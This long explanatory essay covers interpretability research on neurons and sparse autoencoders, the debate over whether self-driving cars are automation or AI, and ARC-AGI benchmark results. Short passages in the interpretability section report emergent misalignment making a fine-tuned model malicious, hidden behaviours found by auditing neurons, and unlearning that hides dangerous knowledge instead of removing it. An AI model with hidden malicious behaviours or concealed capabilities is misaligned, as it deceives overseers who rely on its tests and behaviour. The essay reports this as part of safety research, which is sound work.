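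Early results with autoencoders were encouraging. In 2023 a team at Anthropic studied a small language model with one layer of 512 neurons and rated how interpretable the neurons were on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0. The autoencoder's features were much easier to describe, and Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) describes one that seemed to represent God. In 2024 Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in a much larger model, which then mentioned the bridge whatever the subject.

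Later work undermined these hopes. According to Astral Codex Ten, researchers who looked more closely found that features that had seemed precise were vague. The "God" feature might respond to any loosely religious or awe-filled text, and sometimes to text with no evident connection. Different teams that mapped the same model also got different features. Their maps can differ and still be accurate, because there may be many ways to combine a long list of features to produce the same activity.

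A good average score is not enough to show that a sparse autoencoder's features reflect something the model has learned. In one experiment, researchers trained sparse autoencoders on transformers whose weights were still random, so the networks had learned nothing. The features got similar results on the usual summary scores to those from trained networks. One possible reason is that the input text already has plenty of structure, which survives being mixed by random weights. Some features from trained models do clearly reflect something the model has learned.

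Sparse autoencoders also did poorly in practical comparisons. AxBench, a test that researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere published in 2025, measures how well a method can detect a concept in a model's activity and steer the model's answers towards that concept. Autoencoders were worse at detection than simple methods, such as taking the model's average activity on texts that contain the concept and subtracting its average on texts that do not. Adjusting autoencoder features also steered the model less well than asking for the concept in the prompt.

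Comparing the two methods on detection is a little unfair to sparse autoencoders, because the simple method starts with examples of the concept, while a sparse autoencoder has to find features without being told what to look for. The main attraction of sparse autoencoders was that they might find concepts nobody had thought of. But a developer who wants to know whether a model is lying needs a method that works, and Astral Codex Ten reports that lie detectors built from these maps of features generally did no better than simpler methods. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes a warning from Anthropic's Chris Olah that a large part of what is inside neural networks may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

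### Cammarata's case for reading neurons directly

Nick Cammarata worked with Olah on the cat-and-car neuron and helped to spread the superposition hypothesis. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argued that they had misread the evidence, though he presents this as a working hypothesis. He now works at Goodfire, an interpretability startup that investors valued at $1.25 billion in February.

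Cammarata looked again at the pictures that most strongly activate neuron 4e:55 in the old image model and asked what single thing they might have in common. Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* quotes him as saying he saw almost at once that it was "a V-shape neuron". A cat's face narrows towards the chin, and the front of a car makes a similar shape when seen at an angle. The neuron also responds to foxes' faces, V-shaped flames, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. It does not respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, and round shapes reduce its activity.

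Someone who thought the neuron detected cats and cars would not expect it to respond to a pool table, but someone who thought it detected V shapes would. The V-shape description is better because it covers cases that the old one leaves out. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, and that they share the V shape.

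Cammarata also reconsiders the only circuit that he and Olah had published as an example of superposition. (A circuit is a group of connected units that carry out an identifiable step of computation.) In that circuit, a feature for cars seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. Cammarata and Olah had assumed that the network was storing "car" there for later neurons to recover. He now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit that would serve as an example.

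When researchers first studied the image model Inception v1, they could interpret almost no neurons in its last layer. Cammarata blames design flaws that made the later layers learn badly. He retrained the model with later design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smallest ones covered broader concepts. A small network might have one neuron for all cars, while a large one has separate neurons for different kinds. If networks dealt with a shortage of neurons by packing unrelated concepts together, the smallest versions should have been the most jumbled, but he did not find this.

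Cammarata explains most of the remaining oddities by what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts responding during training to things related to what it already detects. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think the three were unrelated. Another neuron, in a leading language model, responded mostly to "pr" but also to some encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. When Cammarata decoded the addresses, he found "pr" words in them too.

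If he is right, researchers can study a network's own neurons without building a second network to untangle them. He also expects the work to get easier, because each neuron they identify limits what its neighbours could be doing, much as each word in a crossword limits the words that cross it.

### From 1.7% to 90%

The most quoted figures in the debate concern language models. In 2023 Cammarata was part of a team at OpenAI that used GPT-4 to describe the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an earlier language model. By the team's most generous measure, about 5,200 of them (1.7%) were interpretable. Cammarata has now re-examined the same model with newer AI tools, and he estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have just one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

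GPT-2 XL did not change between 2023 and 2026, so the results differ because of the tools and what the researchers counted. The sample size is not a serious weakness, since chance would move a 70% result from 500 neurons by only about four percentage points either way. The difference in what the two studies measured matters more. In 2023, GPT-4 wrote a description of each neuron, and the team scored the description by how well it predicted the neuron's activity across a text. A neuron could have one main meaning and still fail this test if the description was clumsy or the neuron was also weakly active elsewhere.

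Cammarata gives even higher figures for Qwen3-32B, a more recent model from the Chinese company Alibaba. He counts each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately, as two "poles", because they can have different jobs. He estimates that roughly 90% of the poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He says he found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters.

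He calls these audits preliminary and says the numbers depend on what one counts. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so someone who counts the weak responses might say it has three jobs. His own software once listed several unrelated jobs for this neuron because it looked only at earlier words and missed that the neuron was often predicting "boat" as the next word. Mowshowitz considers the essay an important contribution, but points out that nobody has shown a like-for-like rise from 1.7% to 90%.

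### Whether "one job" means enough

Neel Nanda told reporters that the work was interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* adds that he thinks the essay's standard for a single meaning is too loose, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

Hyperdimensional uses an invented example to support Cammarata, but the example also shows why this matters. A neuron responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin. The list looks random until someone notices that Italy produces all six. That explanation might be right, but a clever person or AI system can find something in common between almost any six things, so an explanation written after seeing the list proves little. Whoever proposes it should have to predict how the neuron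 will respond to things that were not on the list, such as Parmesan or a Japanese sports car.

Other critics doubted that the descriptions would help much even if they were correct. Chris Potts of Stanford, who worked on AxBench, said the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

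Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% do not contradict each other, because they measure different things. Someone could accurately label 90% of neurons and still be unable to explain how those neurons produce a paragraph of legal advice. *Media Monitor* reports that Cammarata thinks some readers have taken his claims too far, and that he accepts it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

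### Testing the descriptions

In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), a technical paper on a language model called Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents ran experiments on the model's neurons and wrote a short description of each one they studied. To test each description, a second AI system, the judge, used only that description to predict what the neuron would do.

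The judge could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage of text had activated the neuron or been chosen at random. This is a fairly easy test. If a neuron responds to Colorado, even the vague description "American states" would be enough to identify the right passages, because random text seldom mentions any state.

A harder test measured how well the description could replace the neuron. The researchers switched a neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, and then replaced its strong activations with the judge's word-by-word guesses. This repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired in this way. The agents also used the descriptions to write texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which would be hard to do if the descriptions were merely plausible.

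The paper's conclusions are more cautious than the essay's. Tigges and colleagues say that most neurons have one role or one dominant role, but that some are polysemantic. Their descriptions work best when a neuron is strongly active. They argue that strong activations matter most, because setting the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero for each piece of text raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

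An independent test suggests that this last result is partly due to the choice of model. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which many of the neurons are grouped into "experts" and a router picks a few experts for each token. Tigges and colleagues removed neurons only from the chosen experts, not from a shared expert that is always switched on. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, calculated that the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, rather than 7.8%, when the shared expert is included. Choosing the most active neurons across the whole model would lower the figure to 12%.

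The same study measured 23 downloadable models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. This makes a large model's working very hard to follow in practice, because even if every neuron had a perfect label, a sentence of 20 tokens would involve millions of active neurons. inneratom-ai has not yet tested the claim that 90% of neuron poles have one main job.

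Shone and Dunlap, who work outside Goodfire, provide more support for Cammarata's view. They looked at both what activates each neuron and how it affects the rest of the model. In a language model, each layer adds its results to a running total that later layers use. A neuron always adds the same list of numbers to this total, multiplied by the strength of its activation, which may be negative. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about password-cracking software and one about the Bible. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, because the software is called John the Ripper and the Gospel in question is John's. An automated description of what activates the neuron does not mention the name.

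In the cases they sampled, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This fits Cammarata's suggestion that researchers should ask how a neuron affects the flow of information as well as what it responds to. But the "John" neuron still has to act with many others to produce a correct answer, and knowing its effect does not explain why the model used it for these two questions but not a third.

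### What labelled neurons tell a developer

Some overlap between neurons is unavoidable, even if each has only one function. In GPT-2 XL, all 307,200 neurons add to a running total of 1,600 numbers. At most 1,600 directions in a space of that size can be at right angles to one another, so many neurons must affect the total in partly similar ways. Later layers respond to the combined result, which nobody can predict from a single neuron's label.

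This is why Nanda has doubts about safety. Hindustan Times reports that he worries researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee a complete picture. A neuron for pointed objects seems harmless, but together with a neuron for socks it might form part of a plan to take over the world. The example is deliberately absurd, but checking for such combinations would take an enormous amount of work. GPT-2 XL is tiny by current standards, yet its neurons form about 47 billion pairs, not counting groups of three or more.

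Cammarata thinks mapping a whole network may be easier than searching for one dangerous part of it. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, he argues that "deception" is probably too crude a label for whatever makes a model behave deceptively, and that researchers will find the real components only by looking. He says the idea that this might be most of what interpretability needs is highly speculative.

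Developers can find some uses for individual neurons without a complete map of the network. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what activates them and what they contribute, then tested them on safety tasks. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. They were about as good as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour. A developer who already has thousands of examples of a problem may therefore do better to train a detector than to use neurons as one.

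Reading neurons helps more when the developer does not know what to look for. Shone and Dunlap compared models' neurons before and after fine-tuning. Some of the fine-tuned models had emergent misalignment, the effect that made GPT-4o malicious after training on insecure code. The comparison helped an auditor find behaviours hidden in the fine-tuned models. They also found that fine-tuning reused functions that neurons already had, which may help explain how a small set of examples can change a model's behaviour so widely.

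They then examined models that other researchers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about cybersecurity. Such models do badly on questions about the subject, so a developer who relied on test scores would conclude that the knowledge was gone. Judging by the neurons, most of the training methods seemed to have hidden the knowledge without removing it.

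## The case that self-driving cars and similar systems are only automation

People who call self-driving cars "just automation" seldom have the inside of a network in mind. The phrase covers at least four different claims:

- The car follows rules that people wrote by hand.
- It has skill at one task and no general intelligence.
- It has no mind and no goals of its own.
- "AI" is a sales term, and "automation" is a more honest name for the same technology.

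Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the others. A network may be trained rather than programmed with hand-written rules and still be good at only one task, and a person who believes everything AI companies report about their products may still deny that any of those products has a mind. Only the claim about hand-written rules bears directly on whether a car's builders understand it. In conversation, many people who say "automation" mean that the car follows such rules, but the writers who have argued most carefully for the word generally mean something else.

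### Toasters and trained networks

Katja Grace's *Automated intelligence is not AI* (2020) comes closest to the claim about fixed rules. Writing for AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, Grace objects to using the term "AI" for anything that takes over human mental work. Before toasters, somebody had to hold bread near a fire, watch it and judge when it was done. A toaster instead keeps the bread at the right distance from a predictable heat source for the right time. Similarly, a rabbit-shaped mould replaces a chocolate carver's knowledge of what rabbits look like. Designing the mould took intelligence, but nobody would call the mould itself intelligent.

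Grace's explanation is that people can deal with a problem by thinking about it each time or by building an inflexible tool that happens to do exactly what they need. Thinking is useful for everything, so people usually start with it. If the same problem keeps coming back, building the tool becomes worthwhile.

A driverless train on a closed track fits this description well, because the rails steer it and fences keep people out of the way. The two-second braking rule also fits, since it replaces a driver's judgement with one division. A robotaxi is harder to fit, because it drives on streets built for human drivers and has to recognise pedestrians in images its engineers have never seen. Grace does not discuss cars. Her argument shows that a machine could take over a driver's job without being AI, but not that the machines now doing that job are like toasters.

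François Chollet's 2022 essay *AI is cognitive automation, not cognitive autonomy* uses "automation" much more broadly. Chollet created Keras, a popular software library for building neural networks, so he knows that nobody writes a network's behaviour by hand. By "cognitive automation" he means putting human concepts into software and using it to do tasks that people normally do. Programmers can write the rules themselves or fit a curve to a large number of labelled examples, which is how he describes deep learning. He considers the second method more practical for many hard problems, and he counts both as automation.

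He compares AI to a cartoon character. Animators can draw every frame by hand or record an actor's movements, but either way the character performs only the scenes they planned. Proof that a car relies on trained networks would therefore not refute his view.

However, Chollet thought hand-written software explained much of the success of driverless cars. Companies had spent about $100 billion on them in ten years, roughly half the cost of the Apollo programme after inflation, and the cars that Waymo and Cruise were running in San Francisco and Phoenix could handle only a controlled subset of driving situations. He credited even this to years of engineering and "millions of lines of human-written code", and denied that the companies had done it by adding data and enlarging a network. The number of lines shows how much work people put in but not which decisions the code makes, since a company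 also needs a great deal of code to read sensors, record journeys and train networks.

### Minds and marketing

Erik Larson, who wrote *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, is mainly concerned with minds. Mind Matters' *Surprise* (2025) reprints the first part of his 2016 essay against futurists who expect AI to come alive. A chess program plays chess, he writes, and a self-driving car drives. Even enthusiasts admit that these systems are narrow. He adds that a system can keep improving at a narrow job without acquiring motives, a personality or an inner life.

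In 2025 he added that language models had introduced a third kind of system, between narrow and general AI, which he calls "Wide AI". He still classes these models as automation, although they can talk about almost anything. So for him, neither a machine's range of skills nor any number of safe miles in a robotaxi can show that a system is more than automation.

Larson is a fellow of the Discovery Institute, and the centre there that he writes for is openly committed to "human exceptionalism", the view that people differ in kind from machines and other creatures. This commitment is a reason to check his argument but not to dismiss it. A more serious weakness is that the essay gives no test for a mind, so it's hard to say what evidence would count against him. He may well be right about cars, but whether developers understand their systems is a separate question. The fine-tuned GPT-4o that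 recommended antifreeze muffins may have had no mind, but the people who trained it still could not explain why it gave such answers.

In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that "AI" is a marketing term for a loose collection of technologies, and that it encourages people to credit software with human abilities. Mind Matters quotes their alternative description, "AI is automation technology."

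A word can help to sell a product and still describe it correctly, so people's motives for using the word do not show what kind of system a car has. Names still matter when companies sell cars. Tesla sold a system called Full Self-Driving while telling drivers that they had to keep watching the road, and a customer who believed the name could have been killed.

The word "automation" can also mislead people. People who take it to mean that a programmer wrote the rules will expect the manufacturer to be able to explain each decision by finding the rule behind it. Bender and Hanna, who prefer the word, want people to stop overestimating what these systems can do, but it could lead those same people to overestimate how well anyone can explain them.

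### Skill and the ability to acquire it

The claim about general intelligence is the easiest of the four to test, and Chollet has done the most to make it testable. In the 2022 essay he separates "known unknowns" from "unknown unknowns". A child running into the road is a known unknown. A driver never knows when it will happen, but engineers know that it does, so they can collect examples or write a rule, and good automation can handle it. Chollet defines intelligence as the ability to adapt to unknown unknowns, which are situations that the system's creators did not plan for or even understand. He wrote that the AI of 2022 had no such ability.

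He had already defined intelligence more exactly in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Skill is how well a system does a task, and a developer can buy almost any amount of it by programming in more knowledge or supplying more training data. Intelligence is how efficiently the system acquires new skills. Leaving out several details, Chollet's formula is:

intelligence = average over many tasks of (skill reached × generalisation difficulty) / (prior knowledge + experience)

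Prior knowledge is the useful part of the solution the system had before it began learning the task. Experience is the useful information it gained while learning. Generalisation difficulty measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the situations in the final test require beyond what would have been enough for those in training.

Suppose two cars learn to drive equally well in a new city, so both have a skill of 1, and the generalisation difficulty is 0.5 for both. The first began with prior knowledge of 0.2 and gained 0.3 from experience, so it scores (1 × 0.5) / (0.2 + 0.3) = 1. Engineers had programmed the second with most of what it needed, so it began with 0.8 and gained 0.2. It scores (1 × 0.5) / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.5, although passengers would notice no difference between the two cars. If every situation in the city had already appeared in training, the difficulty would be 0 and both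 cars would score 0, however well they drove.

Nobody can calculate these quantities for a real car, because the full definitions depend on the length of the shortest program that solves a task, and no general method can find that length. The formula is still useful because it shows that a practical test has to give the system tasks it has not seen, limit how much its developers can prepare it, and measure how much experience it needs to learn.

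The formula is also hard to reconcile with the later essay, because it produces a scale on which one system can be somewhat more intelligent than another, while the essay calls intelligence and automation "simply two different categories". A system that adapts to a few unplanned situations has a clear place on the scale but doesn't fit either category well.

### Puzzles with a new rule each time

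With the 2019 paper, Chollet published a practical test, a set of puzzles on small coloured grids now called ARC-AGI-1. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) explains that each puzzle usually has two to six examples of a grid before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be that objects move as if pulled by gravity, or that everything disappears except the largest shape. It is different each time, so learning one puzzle's rule does not solve the next puzzle.

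OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and four years later GPT-4o had reached only 5%. Then, in December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within the organisers' $10,000 limit on computing costs, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computation. Simon Willison (2024), a programmer who keeps a blog about AI, quotes Chollet as calling the result "surprising and important" and saying that o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way the GPT models never had. Two years earlier, Chollet had written that AI could not adapt to situations it was not designed for, which was no longer true by his own test.

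The result was limited because o3 had been trained on the public set of practice puzzles. Later work showed how much such training can achieve. Cognizant describes a network with only 75 million parameters, trained only on ARC data, that solved about 76% of a public set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The whole process took a little over four hours on one chip. Its designers had built the network around the structure of the puzzles, for instance by preserving the two-dimensional layout of the grids. It solved about 17% of the harder ARC-AGI-2.

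This network is skilled at only one task and cannot write a letter or add up a bill. It still scored about the same percentage as o3, though on different puzzles. A high score on ARC-AGI-1 is therefore weak evidence of general intelligence unless one also knows how the developers prepared the system.

ARC Prize, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, released the follow-up, ARC-AGI-2, in 2025. People can solve all of its puzzles without training, but the best entry in that year's competition scored 24%. In December 2025 the start-up Poetiq reached 75% on the public puzzles, compared with 60% for the average human test-taker, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). Poetiq had written software that made OpenAI's GPT-5.2 write a program for each puzzle, run it, check the result and correct the mistakes. When a critic objected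 that this might not transfer to practical work, Poetiq replied that its puzzle solver was specialised but the system behind it was not.

The people who designed the cycle of writing and checking deserve some of the credit for such a score. That objection is weaker now that general-purpose models have improved. ARC Prize's *Results*, a table of scores up to 20 November 2026, lists GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

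### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is closer to the situation of a driver in an unfamiliar place, because the system has to act before it knows how things work. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes hundreds of small, hand-designed, turn-based games with no instructions and no stated rules or goal. A player has to experiment, discover what counts as winning, and use what it has learned on harder levels. When the games appeared on 25 March 2026, people could complete all of them, and leading AI scored 0.26%.

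Those two figures are not on the same scale. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains how the scoring works. The organisers gave each game to ten people who had never played it and took the second-best performance as the standard. For each level that a model completes, its score is:

(actions the person needed / actions the model needed)²

A model that takes 40 actions where the person took 20 scores 25%, and one that takes fewer than the person scores at most 100%. Thinking does not count as an action. The organisers planned to stop a model once it had taken about five times as many actions as the person, and completing a level at that limit would still earn 4%. An average below 1% therefore means the models failed nearly all the levels, especially the later ones, which carry more weight.

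The same article reports an experiment that could serve as a definition of automation in Chollet's sense. Researchers gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a harness (software around a model that controls what it sees and remembers) that they had written for one game. The model scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on a game the harness was not made for. The researchers had done nearly all the adapting in advance.

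The scores then rose very quickly. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, released three months later. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 that same July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for September, 62.7% and 99.9%, from running the same model in two ways. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) adds the standard scores for later models.

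| Model, with month of result in 2026 | Standard set-up | Set-up that preserves the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, March | 0.37% | — |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 30.2% | — |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 70.3% | 100% |

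In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. In the other set-up, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, the model also keeps its reasoning from one move to the next, and software condenses the record when it grows too long. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, many researchers have pointed out that Astra's higher score depended on a proprietary version of this software, which rival developers cannot use.

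According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts such general settings if every customer can use them and the results state the settings and the cost. He rules out any harness made for the test or containing knowledge of its format. This distinction seems right for the question here. The harness that raised Opus 4.6 to 97.1% contained a human solution to a game, while the provider adapter only lets the model keep its reasoning between moves, as human players do. The standard scores are still better for comparing companies fairly, and even those rose from below 1% to 81.2% in eight months.

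ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. It turned each unfamiliar game into a short list of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking positions and planning moves. More thinking often made it cheaper to run because it needed fewer moves. In the standard set-up, it scored 38.6% at medium effort for about $48,000 and 62.7% at maximum effort for about $26,000.

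Gary Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, took this as support for his long campaign to give AI explicit models of the world built from symbols. A frequent critic of AI companies' claims, he did not accept the result as proof of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which ARC Prize defines as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person. He wanted to know how robust the new ability was, and regretted that people outside OpenAI knew so little about how the system works.

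The best reason for doubt is that developers may have prepared for this kind of game. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after ARC-AGI-3 and its format became public, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles without using the real ones. The Decoder compares Opus 5's ARC-AGI-3 results with those on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games owned by the researcher Guanghan Ning, where the model improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. In a Witness game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, but in one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same type, though his test cannot show what data Anthropic used.

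Other results suggest that being good at puzzles does not automatically give a model this skill. ARC Prize lists Inkling 2 Small from Thinking Machines at 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, and an October version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash at 78.1% and 5.81%. Astra did not improve at everything, either. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that Astra ranked clearly ahead of every other model on Epoch AI's index, which combines more than 50 tests, but scored 61 points on an index from the firm Artificial Analysis, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol.

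Even so, it is no longer credible to say flatly that these models cannot adapt to anything their creators did not plan for. Their creators may have planned for games in general, but they did not write or see the rules of each hidden game. "Skill at one task" does not describe these models, which also write software. Faisal reports that the ARC Prize team sees the abilities needed for ARC-AGI-3 at work in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. According to Pixel Magazine, Chollet said that progress had been twice as fast as he had forecast, and he moved his prediction for AGI to an earlier date.

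ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI. ARC Prize's games are small, respond to the same action in the same way every time, and have a definite way to win, unlike most situations in life. The organisation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas as well as known ones. The scores also leave out part of Chollet's formula, because they count a model's actions in a game but not the trillions of words it learned from beforehand. To limit the advantage of this earlier training, the designers build the games using only basic ideas that nearly everyone has, so knowledge of history or chemistry doesn't help.

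ARC Prize tests "goal-setting", which in its games means working out what counts as winning. Even a perfect score would not test Larson's claim that these systems have no goals of their own, because somebody else chose to have the model play, and it could get that score whether or not it wanted anything.

### Cars in situations nobody planned for

The ARC-AGI scores of language models show that trained networks can adapt to new situations. A car built from such networks might therefore adapt too, but evidence that a particular car does has to come from how it drives on the road.

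In 2022 Chollet wrote that driverless cars were still "very, very far from generalizing to all locales". By the end of 2025, Waymo was carrying passengers without a driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. This is more than he seemed to expect, but Waymo maps each city's streets in detail and drives them with a person behind the wheel before it lets the public in, so its expansion is not a clean test of adaptation. In Chollet's formula, this preparation counts as prior knowledge, and it leaves the car little need to generalise.

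The British company Wayve has tried something closer to what Chollet asks for. Its system learns to drive from data and does not use detailed maps of each city. In 2025 Wayve reported that it had adapted the system from British to American roads in eight weeks, using about 500 hours of additional driving data from the United States. This is impressive for a system that had learned to drive on the left. British tourists adapt to American roads with far less practice, although they also had years of experience of the world before learning to drive. Wayve kept a person in the driving seat to take over if necessary, so its result is weaker evidence about safety than Waymo's service is.

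Accidents provide another kind of evidence. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, one of the two companies in Chollet's essay. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her and stopped. It then pulled over, dragging her about six metres underneath it. Its software had misclassified the crash as a side collision, and Cruise had designed it to move out of traffic in such cases. That is sensible after an ordinary side collision, but a human driver who knew that a person was under the car would have stayed where they were. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, and Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

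On 20 December 2025, about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco lost electricity after a fire at a substation, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo cars stopped at junctions and stayed there, blocking other traffic, and the company suspended its service that evening.

Waymo said its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask a person at the company to confirm that it is safe to go. It said the cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday. But the outage produced so many requests at once that the staff fell behind, and cars waited in the road for an answer.

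Waymo had anticipated dark traffic lights, and its cars could generally handle one. It had not prepared for hundreds of lights failing together while a large fleet asked for help with all of them. A human driver would have noticed after a few junctions that the whole district had lost power and that waiting for instructions was making things worse. But the 7,000 crossings show that the cars were not helpless without working lights. Nobody can calculate a success rate from Waymo's figure without knowing how many junctions the cars failed to cross promptly.

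Both incidents support the claim that these cars have a skill at driving but not a general ability to cope with whatever happens. They do not show that the cars run on hand-written rules, because a trained network can also misclassify a collision or be too cautious at a junction if its training included nothing similar. After the power cut, Waymo said it would give its cars information about outages so that they could cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights are out. The company's engineers had adapted to the new situation for the cars, as we would expect from Chollet's account of automation.

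## The case that self-driving cars are artificial intelligence

People who call self-driving cars AI point out that AI researchers built many of the early ones. In 2005 a Volkswagen named Stanley won a 132-mile race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert. Sebastian Thrun, who led its team, was running Stanford University's AI laboratory at the time. The European Union has since written a legal definition of AI, and its officials use self-driving cars as an example. Researchers and lawmakers define the term far more broadly than Chollet, who reserves "intelligence" for efficiency in learning new skills. People who call the cars AI do not usually claim that they could cope with any emergency.

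### Definitions based on behaviour

The name "artificial intelligence" comes from a 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. John McCarthy and three colleagues described the problem as making a machine "behave in ways that would be called intelligent if a human were so behaving". The proposal did not require a particular method. Its list of topics included networks of artificial neurons, but the most advanced program at the workshop, the Logic Theorist, did not use them. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw had written it to search for proofs using rules of logic. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a work on the foundations of mathematics. McCarthy later defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world.

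Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig organize their textbook, the standard one in the field, around the rational agent. An agent is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them. A rational agent uses what it has sensed and the knowledge it started with to choose the action with the best expected result by a stated measure. One of their main examples is an automated taxi, whose trips should be safe, fast, legal and comfortable.

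Suppose the taxi's cameras pick up a dark shape on the road. Its designers have set the cost of hitting a pedestrian at 1,000 points and the cost of braking for nothing at 1 point. If the software puts the probability of a pedestrian at *p*, and braking always avoids the collision, then:

average cost of driving on = 1,000 × *p*

average cost of braking = 1 × (1 − *p*)

If *p* is 1%, the taxi loses 10 points on average by driving on and 0.99 by braking, so it should brake. The average losses are equal when *p* is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. The definition of a rational agent does not specify where *p* comes from. A programmer could write a formula that calculates it from the size and position of the shape, or a trained network could supply it.

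For several decades most successful AI systems were of the hand-written kind. In the 1970s researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, which advised doctors on serious bacterial infections, from several hundred rules that they worked out with specialists. Programs like this are called expert systems. One of MYCIN's rules applies to a blood infection when the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body and the bacteria probably entered through the gut. It gives evidence of strength 0.7 that the bacteria are of a type called *Bacteroides*. If a second rule supports the same conclusion, MYCIN combines the two strengths, *a* and *b*, as follows:

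combined strength = *a* + *b* × (1 − *a*)

With strengths of 0.7 and 0.4, the result is 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 0.82. MYCIN calculated this number, which appears in none of its rules, from knowledge that people had given it.

In a 1979 test, eight specialists judged treatments for ten meningitis patients without knowing who had proposed each one. They rated 65% of MYCIN's proposals acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five members of Stanford's medical faculty. MYCIN could also list the rules behind its advice.

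AI researchers would therefore have called a car AI even if people had written every rule in it. That is a good answer to the claim that a rule-based car cannot be AI, but it weakens the link between the two disputes, because if MYCIN is AI, a machine can be AI even when its makers can explain its decisions.

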